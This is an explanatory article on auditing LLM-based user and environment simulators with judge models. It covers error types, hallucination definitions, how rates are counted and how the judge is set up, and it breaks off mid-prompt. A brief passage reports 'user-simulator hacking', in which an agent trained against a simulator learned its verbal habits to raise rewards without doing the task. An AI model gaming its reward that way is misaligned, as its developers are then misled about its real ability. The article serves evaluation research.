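# Auditing a Simulator Model with a Stronger Judge Model: Agreement, Hallucination Rates and Limits

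## What it means to check a simulator with a second model

Developers of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking) often test them without real people or systems, using another language model to simulate the customer, the website or the tools. This simulator invents its responses and can get them wrong, so developers have a separate model, usually a stronger one, grade them. They report the grades as an accuracy, an error rate or a measure of agreement with human raters. The meaning of those figures depends on how the developers set up the check.

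Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to check the simulated users in *JFTA-Bench*, a test of whether a language model can trace faults in complex systems, from power grids to elevators, by questioning a user about symptoms. They wanted the users to talk like non-experts on site, vaguely and with hedges, so they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play them. They compared four versions: the base model, one fine-tuned on example replies (SFT), and two trained by reinforcement learning, with the algorithms PPO and GRPO. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 3 for vagueness and from 0 to 2 for naturalness. Under its instructions, a flat statement that the charging system is working normally earns no points for vagueness, while a remark that the charging light blinked once after a few seconds, which felt a bit odd, earns all three. Two people scored 50 examples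 on the same scales to find out how far GPT-4o's scores could stand in for human ones.

All three graders put PPO first and the base model last, so someone choosing a version to use would get the same answer from each. They scored SFT and GRPO almost equally. GPT-4o gave SFT 3.75 points out of 5 and GRPO 3.67, while one person gave the two identical totals and the other separated them by 0.02. The graders differed much more over the size of the scores. One person gave the base model 2.94 points and the other gave it 1.54. They also disagreed about how much the training had helped. Between the base model and PPO, GPT-4o's scores rose by 2.25 points, one person's by 1.86 and the other's by only 0.72.

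The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because GPT-4o apparently graded a larger set of replies than the people did. The average of fifty whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.02. All of the people's averages are, but several of GPT-4o's are not (2.29 and 1.51, for instance), and GPT-4o's averages are the same ones that appear in the paper's main results. In any case, Wang and colleagues compare only averages, which don't show how often GPT-4o and the people agreed about a particular reply.

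In the main results, the PPO version also scores 99.98% on "correctness", which was measured without GPT-4o. With each sentence, the simulated user fills in three hidden fields: the kind of request it received, the fault in question, and whether the request gets a yes or a no. A reply counts as correct if these fields exactly match the right answers. The model under test, however, reads the sentence rather than the fields. GPT-4o read the sentence and the question, but its prompt did not include the faults the simulated user was supposed to have. So the simulated user could mark a fault as present while writing a vague, natural sentence suggesting that all was well. Nothing indicates that this happened often, but neither measure would detect it.

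### The parties and the script

Such a check involves four parties. The *agent under test* is the AI system that the developers want to evaluate or train. The *simulator* is the language model that plays the user, tool or environment the agent interacts with. The *judge* is a separate model that grades the simulator's output. *Human raters* are people whose grades serve as a standard for checking the judge's grades.

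A simulator's *script* is everything its developers told it to follow, which can include a goal, a persona, hidden facts, a tool's specification, and rules about what to disclose and when. The script for a simulated airline customer may be only a paragraph long. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), one model plays two workers and the shops of Cairo, and its script includes a file of facts about the city that is about 195 kilobytes. The agent does not see the script. The judge may see it, but in JFTA-Bench it did not.

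### Why developers check, and why they use a model

The most obvious reason to use a judge model is volume. JFTA-Bench has 3,130 test cases that average about 41 turns, so running one agent through it once produces well over 100,000 turns, and each additional agent produces a new set. People can read only a sample of these. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents at a bank, two annotators labelled every user utterance in 194 conversations, which covered only two conversations per task. A judge model can read every turn for a small fraction of what human readers cost, and developers can run it again whenever they change the simulator.

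Simulators need this kind of check because their unnoticed errors affect the agent's score. *τ-Knowledge* warns that such errors might "unfairly penalize or reward agents", and there is evidence of both.

A Japanese version of a well-known customer-service test shows the penalty clearly. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to every failed conversation. Of the agent GLM-5.2's 342 retail conversations, 63 failed. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of those failures to the simulated customer, usually because it ended the conversation before the task was finished, and only 23 to the agent. The judge could be wrong, but a further experiment supports its attributions. When Yano and colleagues gave the simulated customer its general guidelines in English instead of Japanese, GLM-5.2's successes rose from 279 to 305, while those of another agent, Qwen3.5-397B,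 rose only from 291 to 299. The change moved GLM-5.2 ahead of Qwen3.5-397B, although the margins are small enough for chance to have played a part. A reader who saw only the ranking would have had no reason to suspect the simulated customer.

Undeserved rewards are harmful mostly in training. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping agent with a language model that simulated an online shop and predicted whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. They then replayed the agent's actions in the benchmark's actual code. The simulator's predictions were wrong in 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts, depending on the version of the agent, and most of these errors were false successes, meaning purchases that passed in the simulation but failed in the code. False successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts after 30 updates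 of the agent to 131 after 75. After 120 updates, the agent trained in the simulator succeeded on 51.5% of test tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained on the real code.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls a similar risk with simulated users "user-simulator hacking". An agent's rewards rose faster and higher when it trained against a simulator with little randomness in its replies than when it trained against a more varied one. The paper interprets this as the agent learning the simulator's verbal habits at the expense of the task. That may be right, but reward curves alone cannot rule out that the less random simulator was just easier to deal with.

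Developers also can't count on the agent to notice the simulator's errors. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), language models simulate environments that keep track of a changing state, such as the contents of a database. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, the feedback gave the agent no sign of the error in 60% to 73% of the cases with a wrong state. The agent then continues, and its run is scored despite the error.

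### Three comparisons behind one percentage

When a developer writes that a simulator is "98% accurate", the number may come from any of three comparisons.

A second model may compare the simulator with its script. This is usually called *script fidelity*, and the 99.98% in JFTA-Bench measures it, at least for the hidden fields. So do the counts in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 read the simulated user's goal and the full transcript of each failed conversation and labelled every departure from the goal. These comparisons do not test whether the script itself is accurate, as Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge. In their simulated Cairo, a separate model audits every trial and can catch departures from the file of facts, but some of the shops in that file are the developers' own guesses, and none of their checks measures how far those guesses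 are from the real city.

The number may instead measure how often the judge agrees with human raters. For *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers compared two simulated versions of each of 100 real conversations and picked the one whose user was more faithful to the original. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, made the same choice in 88 cases. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra assigned causes to failed conversations, and a researcher who reviewed its labels changed 1 of 100 in the third batch. Reviewing labels is a less strict test than assigning them from scratch. High agreement also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, since the judge and raters could agree perfectly that it errs in half its replies.

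The number may also compare the simulator with the real users or systems it stands for, to measure its *realism*. Measuring the realism of simulated users requires real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 participants play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and scoring. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out required information or gave wrong information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, and in 12.2% to 23.6% with human users, depending on the group of speakers.

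Some published figures fall under more than one heading. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), people working without a judge model read 312 replies by a simulated user and asked whether a human with the same information would have responded similarly. That question is partly about the script and partly about realism. They rejected four replies, an error rate of 1.3%. Summarizing the result as "about 99% accurate" leaves out both what was checked and the fact that people did the checking.

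An invented exchange shows how the comparisons can give different results. In the script, Dana bought a kettle three weeks ago under order number 4471, wants to return it because the lid leaks, and will give the order number if asked. The agent plays a shop assistant and asks for the number.

The simulator might answer, "My order number is 4471. I purchased the kettle three weeks ago and wish to return it because the lid leaks." Every detail fits the script, and both the judge and the human raters pass the reply. But perhaps the shop's real customers mostly respond to this question with a complaint, a guess, or the number of another order. In that case, script fidelity and agreement are high but realism is poor, and an agent that does well with Dana may do badly with real customers.

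Suppose the simulator answers, "Hang on, I can't find it. I think my sister ordered it?" Plenty of real customers talk like this, but in the script Dana knows her number and there is no mention of a sister. A judge that has the script should flag the reply, but one that sees only the question and the reply, as in JFTA-Bench, would probably pass it as natural. Human raters who saw the same two lines probably would too, so they would agree perfectly with the judge even though both had missed the error.

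A reply such as "4471, I think? The lid leaks" fits the script and sounds like a customer. But if the developers forgot to include the order number in the judge's prompt, the judge may well flag the number as invented, even though raters with the full script would accept it. The published error rate would then include a correct reply as a simulator error.

### How simulated users and model judges came together

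According to *DuetSim* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024), researchers first built simulated users from sets of rules, starting in about 2005, later trained neural networks on recorded dialogues, and then turned to large language models, which need little more than a prompt. The rule-based users produced stilted language but kept to the goal. In tests on MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task dialogues, a rule-based user achieved its goal 97% of the time, while a single prompted model with a tighter limit on the number of turns did so 30% of the time. *DuetSim* adds a second model that reads each draft reply and returns it with comments if it finds a mistake. With ChatGPT as the underlying model, this raised the success rate from 67% to 74%.

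*τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service test that *J-tau* adapts, uses a language model to play an airline or retail customer from written instructions. A program then compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The code, *tau bench*, has an optional setting in which another model step checks whether the customer's reply is satisfactory. In both designs, the second model filters out some bad replies before the agent sees them, but this gives no estimate of how many remain.

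At first, people estimated simulators' error rates. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted the simulated customer's errors by hand and found an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks, with critical errors at 12%. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, where simulated phone controls limited what the customer could do and see, the rates were 16% and 6%. Meanwhile, it was becoming common to use models to grade all kinds of text, and developers began using them to grade simulated conversations too. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), one version of GPT-4o played the user, a later version rated the conversations, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones.

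By late 2026, models were doing much of the reviewing that Barres and colleagues had done by hand. To choose a simulator for *J-tau*, Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check every utterance by three candidates, each in conversation with three different agents. Even for the best candidate, it found some error in 54% to 63% of conversations, and an error serious enough to affect the result in 18% to 24%. The human annotators of *τ-Knowledge* had found task-critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations, or 2%. Some gap is to be expected because the simulators, languages and tasks differ. The reviewers and their definitions of a serious error also differ, so the percentages cannot show how much of the gap is due to the simulators.

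## Defining the errors and what to count

Reviewers can't grade a simulator consistently on whether it "behaves well", because each may have different faults in mind. Developers therefore break the question into smaller yes-or-no questions. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve for simulated customers. Its judge reads the script and the whole conversation, and the judge's prompt gives the conditions for passing and failing each question. For instance, if the agent asks "Is your email test@gmail.com?" and the script contains no such address, the customer fails by saying yes and passes by correcting the agent or being unsure.

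### Eight common errors

Dana, the invented customer with the leaking kettle, can illustrate the most common errors. Her script gives her order number, 4471, and she should reveal it only when the assistant asks. Suppose the script also mentions a toaster, order 5120, that she wants to keep.

| Error | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the script | Dana says she bought the kettle yesterday | Yes |
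| Adding an unsupported fact | She says she paid with a gift card | Yes |
| Agreeing to a false detail | The assistant asks, "Order 4417, right?" and she says yes | Yes |
| Mixing up entities | She gives 5120 as the kettle's order number | Yes |
| Withholding a fact | The assistant asks for the order number and she ignores the question | No |
| Disclosing too early | She gives the order number in her first message | No |
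| Ending too soon | She says goodbye before asking to return the kettle | No |
| Leaving the role | She writes, "My instructions are to wait until you ask" | No |

A simulator hallucination is a statement that neither the script nor the preceding conversation supports. The first four errors fit that definition. In the other four, everything Dana says may be true, and the error is in what she leaves out, when she speaks or whose voice she uses. A single reply can fit both groups. If Dana answers "I don't know the number" instead of ignoring the question, she both withholds a fact and makes a false statement about what she knows.

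When a simulated user has its own tools, the preceding conversation includes their results. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) graded seven simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks. One of them, a phone customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function that does this, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. A judge that saw only the chat would have had no reason to object.

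Other definitions of hallucination are wider. *HAD* (2025) classifies hallucinations in generated text in general, with separate categories for contradicting the input and for adding baseless information. But it also counts failing to follow instructions about format, length, subject or tone as hallucination, so Dana's early disclosure might well qualify. Two developers using different definitions could therefore publish very different hallucination rates for the same conversations.

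Under the narrower definition, a hallucination rate leaves out many of a simulator's errors. When Zheng and colleagues tested an ordinary prompted simulator on retail tasks, their judge found invented information in 16.1% of conversations, agreement to ungrounded details in 8.0% and confused entities in 3.9%. Together, these errors affected at most 28% of conversations. Constraint violations, which include early disclosure and accepting an offer that the script rules out, affected 44.8%. Zheng and colleagues' own simulator, which keeps an explicit list of unfinished tasks, cut constraint violations to 21.7% but invented information only to 11.5%, so a developer who tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the improvement.

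### Borderline cases

Suppose Dana says she was making tea for her sister when the lid leaked, but neither the tea nor the sister is in the script. Zheng and colleagues let the simulator add pleasantries such as "Thanks" but fail it for inventing order numbers, names, addresses or business constraints. The sister falls between these two categories, but their prompt also demands "zero tolerance" for invented details, so the judge might fail the simulator for mentioning her.

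*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a test of travel-planning agents, could hardly use so strict a rule, because one of its simulated travellers is instructed to tell long stories about family history and earlier trips, which the simulator has to make up. Its human raters count an addition as a hallucination only if it is a requirement or preference that changes the task, such as a need for a gym. This seems the better rule for testing an agent, since the tea has no bearing on what the shop assistant should do. But if Dana adds that her sister is coming back on Friday and she needs a working kettle by then, that deadline changes the task, because the assistant might reasonably offer a fast replacement instead of a return.

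A question the script doesn't answer is a harder case. The assistant asks whether Dana still has the box. Under Zheng and colleagues' conditions, she should say she isn't sure, although most real customers would know.

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, use a different convention for simulated patients. Each patient's script comes from a record with 24 fields, which the researchers filled in from a medical exam case. To choose a simulator, they ran 100 consultations per candidate with each of three doctor models and scored every question from the doctor as a hit or a miss, by three rules:

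- If the record answers the question, the patient must give an answer consistent with it.
- If the record cannot answer the question, the patient must say "don't know".
- If the doctor asks about a symptom that the record does not mention, the patient must say no.

Under the third rule, a patient must deny having a fever even if the exam case doesn't mention one. A judge looking for unsupported facts could flag that denial as a hallucination. The rule makes sense for exam cases, which normally include the findings that matter, and a patient who was unsure about every unlisted symptom would make diagnosis very difficult. But the rule requires the scorer to separate absent symptoms from unanswerable questions, and some questions, such as whether the pain has ever woken the patient at night, could fit either category.

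A customer's script gives less reason to read silence as "no". If the shop accepts returns only in the original box, Dana's "no" would decide the outcome based on a fact nobody chose. The developers would do better to mention the box in the script.

Agents also lead simulators into errors. Zheng and colleagues still count a simulated customer's false statement as an error if the agent made a mistake first, but they do not blame the customer for a task that the agent failed to complete. If the customer asks to return some shoes and the agent replies that the system is offline, the customer is not at fault. A customer with a strict limit of $100 also passes by refusing to pay $110, even though the purchase then fails.

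Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, build this division of blame into a running record of the conversation. A language model first splits the simulated user's goal into small components. After every exchange, a model updates the status of each one:

- Tasks and requirements start as "incomplete" and can become "attempted" or "complete". "Attempted" means that the user made a sufficient effort but something outside its control, such as an agent's failure, prevented completion.
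- Facts about the user and rules of behaviour start as "aligned". A single breach makes them "misaligned" for the rest of the conversation.
- Preferences start as "misaligned" and become "aligned" once the user expresses them.

This kind of tracking suits errors that can't be seen in any single reply, such as leaving before the last task. It is less suited to catching early disclosure, because a user who states every preference in the first message is marked as aligned with all of them at once. The user isn't penalized unless the goal includes a separate rule against doing this.

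Blame is harder to assign when the agent says nothing false but makes the simulator's job harder. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, a simulated user had to try a series of bookings in a set order. It followed the whole workflow correctly in 92.8% of cases when the agent repeated the details of each attempt, but in only 62.8% when the agent just named the task that had succeeded or failed. The mistakes were still the simulator's, but an error rate measured with one agent may not hold with another.

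### Claims, turns and conversations

After developers define what counts as an error, they have to choose what to divide the number of errors by. Suppose Dana sends 15 replies in one conversation, each with three factual claims, and gets one claim wrong. Her error rate is 2% by claim, 7% by turn and 100% by conversation.

Counting claims shows how much of the simulator's information is wrong, but someone has to split the replies into claims first, and the count leaves out errors that aren't claims, such as saying goodbye too early. Turns are easier to count. Conversations are usually the most relevant unit for testing agents, since an agent typically passes or fails a whole conversation, and one wrong order number from the simulator may be enough to make it fail.

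Rates per conversation also depend on the number of criteria. Jain and Sandhu use an average of 5.7 criteria per task and pass a simulated user only if it meets all of them. Adding a criterion can therefore lower the pass rate but never raise it.

Zheng and colleagues group their twelve questions into four areas: faithfulness, policy, goals and format. They calculate the share of conversations with no error in each area, then combine the four shares with a harmonic mean:

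score = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The harmonic mean gives extra weight to the weakest area. A simulator that scores 0.95 in three areas and 0.35 in the fourth has a harmonic mean of 0.665, compared with an ordinary average of 0.80. The harmonic mean is useful for comparing simulators, but it is not the share of conversations without errors, which could be no higher than 0.35 in this example.

Some tables count occurrences instead. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, the judge found 304 departures from the goal in one set of 500 conversations. About half were skipped steps or steps in the wrong order. That is 61 departures per 100 conversations, but all of them came from the 137 conversations (27%) that failed.

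### Converting a rate per turn

A rate per turn looks much smaller than the corresponding rate per conversation. If the chance of an error in each turn is p, the chance that a turn is free of errors is 1 − p. If the turns are independent, the chance that all T turns are free of errors is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

If each turn independently has a 2% chance of containing an error, about 26% of 15-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^15) and 55% of 40-turn conversations will contain at least one.

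Independence means that an error in one turn doesn't change the chance of an error in another. This is often unrealistic, because a simulator that has confused two orders may go on confusing them, and some scripts are harder to follow than others. Without this assumption, an error rate of 2% per turn over 15 turns could mean that anywhere from 2% to 30% of conversations contain an error. It would be 2% if those conversations were wrong in every turn, and 30% if no conversation had more than one error. The formula's 26% is near the top of that range.

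Results from *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* suggest how far off the formula can be. The largest simulator tested got all the details of a booking right in 97.0% of steps, and the workflows had between 11 and 38 steps. If the errors had been independent, it would have completed between 31% and 72% of workflows without a mistake. It actually completed 84.6%. Its errors were concentrated in a minority of workflows, perhaps because a simulator that loses its place gets several steps wrong in a row.

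The formula is therefore a rough guide to how many conversations a small error rate per turn could affect. Developers who have the full conversations can count the ones that contain an error.

The human ratings in *COMPASS* show why the unit matters. Qin and colleagues had raters tag 198 replies by simulated travellers, taken from 45 conversations and excluding the opening messages. The percentages in their table are shares of replies:

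- "Factual hallucination", at 6.1%, means that the traveller added a requirement or preference that changed the task.
- "Information revelation failures", at 4.0%, apparently covers travellers who didn't mention a new requirement when their instructions called for it, and possibly also those who made a firm requirement sound optional. The raters had a separate tag for each.
- "Constraint checking failures", at 0.5%, refers to false complaints, such as calling a hotel too expensive when it was within budget. The raters had no specific tag for a traveller who overlooked a real problem, only a general one for other serious errors.

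Qin and colleagues describe the error rates as "very low", but in that passage they cite only the 4% and the 0.5%. The hallucination rate is the highest of the three and corresponds to 12 replies. If each of these came from a different conversation, 27% of the 45 conversations contained an invented requirement. The formula gives a similar figure, 24%, for the average of 4.4 tagged replies per conversation. The share would be lower if some conversations contained several of the 12 replies, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell whether any did. The three rows also can't be added to get a total, because one reply can have several tags.

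### Errors that can change the outcome

The hallucinations that Qin and colleagues count are serious almost by definition, because the agent is scored against the best travel options that meet the script's requirements. If the simulated traveller invents a requirement, such as a hotel with a gym, an agent that follows it may miss the cheapest hotel and lose credit for doing what the traveller asked.

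Other errors don't change the result. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer looking for a hotel finds that several are available. The script says to ask for the expensive ones first and then for the cheapest of those. The customer skips the first step and picks the cheaper of two hotels. The judge marks this as a failure, although both hotels were in the expensive category, so asking for expensive ones would have eliminated neither.

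Jain and Sandhu estimated how much each type of error matters by comparing conversations with and without it. Departures from the goal, such as giving up or accepting a forbidden solution, were fairly rare, with 134 cases in 2,618 conversations. When they occurred, the agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. Early disclosure was much more common, with 480 cases, but the success rate was only 4.3 points lower. These observational comparisons may overstate the harm from departures, because a difficult task can cause the agent to fail and also give the simulated user more occasions to give up.

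Early disclosure changes what the agent has to do. Among successful conversations, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much. This error may be trivial to a developer who only wants to know whether the agent can change a booking, but it matters to one testing whether the agent asks for the information it needs, because the simulator provides some of that information before the agent asks.

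The choice of which errors to count can also change which simulators look best. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth to third among their seven simulated users, and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last.

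## Setting up the judge

Once developers have defined the errors, they have to decide what the judge will read and which questions it will answer. These decisions can affect the results more than the choice of model does.

### Information and ability

A judge can have more information than the simulator, because it can read both the whole transcript and the script, including the script's hidden facts. It can also be a stronger model.

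*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much each advantage helps. Three models judged whether each of 1,100 claims was supported, with and without the document the claim should have been based on. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but even the worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by about 19 points.

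The judge needs to see the source material, as one of their examples shows. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources didn't give enough information to tell. A judge that saw only the reply passed it all three times. When the judge also saw the sources, it found a price range per square foot in them and flagged the reply. Similarly, if Dana gives 5120 as the kettle's order number, even a very intelligent judge can't know without the script that 5120 is the toaster's number.

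A judge's ability matters more when it has something to check against. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the judges had to mark the exact words that were wrong. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.19 to 0.22 without the sources but from 0.34 to 0.48 with them. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that models better at answering questions are generally better at judging other models' answers. But in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately when they were given the correct one.

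Sometimes neither advantage helps. If the script doesn't mention whether Dana still has the kettle's box, even the strongest judge can't tell. A judge can also fail on long texts even when it has all the information. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries of long documents, it scored 68.9% without the documents and only 70.0% with them, although newer models may do better.

A judge may also grade from its own knowledge instead of the script. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in an answer key with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the altered key. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by giving every answer the same grade. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges' most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the altered key. More detailed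 instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem for the weaker judges.

An invented order number is unlikely to cause this conflict, because it won't contradict anything a model learned in training. But scripts can also contain unusual return policies, or guesses about a real city's shops, as in *Memphis*. A judge like GPT-4o might flag a simulator for repeating these correctly. However, the altered keys in this test were often absurd. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o scored 77.1%.

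### What the judge reads

The judge should normally get the same script as the simulator, including the rules of disclosure, along with the conversation and any tool results. Developers should also check that it is the right script, because mixing up two customers' files could do more damage than leaving the script out. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different answer, it made an average of 20.9 false complaints about each correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one.

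Gaps in the script tend to make the judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with lists of acceptable ones. They wrongly rejected 66 answers, mostly because the lists were incomplete, and wrongly accepted only 5. If a judge repeatedly flags the same kind of detail, developers should check whether they forgot to put it in the script.

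Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that giving the judge a sample conversation showing how a good simulated customer behaves would not help. A judge checking news summaries against the original article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When it also had a good summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated any difference from that summary as an error. A sample answer did help with questions that had only one right answer, but Dana can ask to return a kettle in many acceptable ways.

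The judge may not need all of a very long script. In one test, Kumar and colleagues cut the source to the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text, but its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. This could make a long file, such as the 195-kilobyte one in *Memphis*, more manageable. However, the selection might leave out the one line that supports a reply, causing the judge to mark a true statement as invented. Dana's script is short enough to include in full.

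Most judges also need more than one turn of the conversation. A judge that reads only Dana's goodbye can't tell whether she has asked to return the kettle. However, a judge that reads the whole transcript may accept an earlier mistake because a later turn seems to support it. Suppose Dana invents a delivery date in her second message and the assistant repeats it. The judge may take the assistant's reply as support for the date, even though Dana had no basis for it when she wrote it. Developers can avoid this by asking the judge about one message at a time and telling it to count only the script and earlier turns as support. Errors such as ending too soon need a separate question about the whole conversation.

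### One score or several questions

A judge can give one overall score or answer a separate question about each kind of error. Separate questions are less vague, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent judgments.

Another common argument for separate questions is that they help avoid the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality influences the scores for others. For this reason, the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) normally consider one criterion at a time. But the effect may be no worse in models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models and people scoring the same traits in essays, and no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

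Separate questions also let the judge search in the direction that suits each error. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with answers that left out half of what a reference text contained. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed the claims in an answer and looked for each one in the reference, but 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer. When it did both in a single call, it recognized 61%. The difference may be smaller elsewhere, because these answers were incomplete by design, which suits the method that searches for omissions. Listing the answer's claims worked well for answers that contradicted the reference.

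The judge should find invented facts by looking for each of Dana's statements in the script. It should find withheld facts by checking, for each fact in the script, whether the assistant asked for it and whether Dana gave it.

The questions also have to cover the errors that actually occur. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. After each test conversation, a judge passed or failed the agent on three points: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalizing the service. The judge could also note a suspected bug.

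The judge wrote 125 notes across 220 conversations, and 114 of them described problems with the cart's contents or with the step where the customer confirms the order, such as placing an order without a clear "yes". None of the three points covers this kind of error, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent had a tone problem. When people reviewed the agent's conversations, half of the 30 recurring problems they found belonged to categories missing from the rubric.

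The "one in five" in the title refers instead to the share of recurring problems caught by the company's release gate, an automatic check that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 problems that people had found, and in another it caught none of 23 defects. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't respond or breaks a hard-coded rule. It isn't connected to the judge's rubric, so these figures don't measure how many errors the judge noticed.

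Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge detected many of the errors but had nowhere to record them. That is plausible, but they sorted the judge's notes with a keyword search and did not have people check whether the notes were correct. The judge wrote notes about 57% of the conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations from the same testing program, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), so many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms.

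The study covers only one company, and its judge grades an agent rather than a simulator, but the same thing could easily happen with a simulated customer. If the rubric covers only naturalness and politeness, a judge that detects a wrong order number must mark it under one of these or ignore it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, letting errors in them fail a conversation, and showing the judge how the cart changed between turns. They have not tested these changes, and they expect new categories alone to help little with errors that span several turns. Developers can also add an "other" category, as long as someone reads what the judge puts there.

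### Grading both speakers

Some judges label what both speakers do. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), the simulator plays a person talking to an emotional-support chatbot. Its script lists things the person might reveal, from everyday facts to deep fears. The simulator should reveal the more private ones only after the chatbot has earned enough trust.

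The judge labels each of the chatbot's messages with one of eight moves, such as accurately naming a feeling or rushing to give advice, and records what the user reveals in each reply. It doesn't give a score. Instead, a program applies the rules of disclosure to the labels and finds the replies in which the user revealed something too early, so the judge can't apply the rules differently from one conversation to the next. But the result still depends on the labels, and when a model from another family labelled 3,000 turns, its labels exactly matched the main judge's in only 50.9% of them.

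Liu and colleagues also wanted to use the judge on conversations with real people. In their main prompt, they told the judge that the user was a simulator and asked whether the chatbot had kept to its assigned tone. Real conversations had no simulator and no assigned tone, so they wrote a second prompt that left out the question and did not reveal whether the user was real. They used this prompt for both kinds of conversation so that a change of prompt could not explain any difference between real and simulated users.

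Liu and colleagues made another version of the judge that labelled the two speakers in separate calls, because the original labelled both in the same call. In the real conversations, people had seemed to reveal deeper things when the chatbot made more trust-earning moves, with a regression coefficient of +0.490. But when someone confessed a deep fear, the confession itself might have led the judge to label the chatbot's messages as trust-earning. With separate calls, the coefficient fell to +0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to +0.345, so there may be no relationship.

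The separate calls also had less information, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from splitting the call. The call that labelled the chatbot lacked the list of things the user might reveal, and the one that labelled the user lacked the rules for earning trust. Either way, the original relationship depended heavily on how the judge did its labelling.

The same problem could arise with customer-service agents. If a single judge call is used to label both whether the assistant was rude and whether Dana gave up too early, the judge may label the assistant rude because Dana left. Developers who want to study how one behavior affects the other should get the labels in separate judge calls. If they only want to know whether Dana was to blame for leaving, the judge needs to assess both speakers together.

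### Quotes and undecidable cases

Requiring a judge to cite evidence can reduce false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Quotes also make the judge easier to check, since a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the script.

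An exact quote is safer than a summary. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate long documents in its own words before judging, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%. It also makes sense to ask for the quote before the verdict, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end and a quote written after the verdict can only justify it. Kumar and colleagues did not test the order separately.

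Judges also need an "undecidable" option for when evidence is missing. If part of the transcript is cut off, a judge that can answer only "yes" or "no" has to guess. But a judge may not use this option when it should. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined to grade more often as the answers became harder to judge, but the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never declined.

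Developers should report how often the judge called a reply undecidable, because the way they count these replies can change the error rate considerably. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 replies, flags 50 as errors and calls 100 undecidable. The error rate is 5% if the undecidable replies count as correct, 5.6% if developers leave them out and 15% if they count as errors.

### A specimen prompt

This prompt, written for Dana's case, checks one message for invented or incorrect facts:

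```
Below are a customer's script, with numbered lines, and the
customer's conversation with a shop assistant, with numbered turns.

List every fact about the customer's orders in turn 6.
For each fact:

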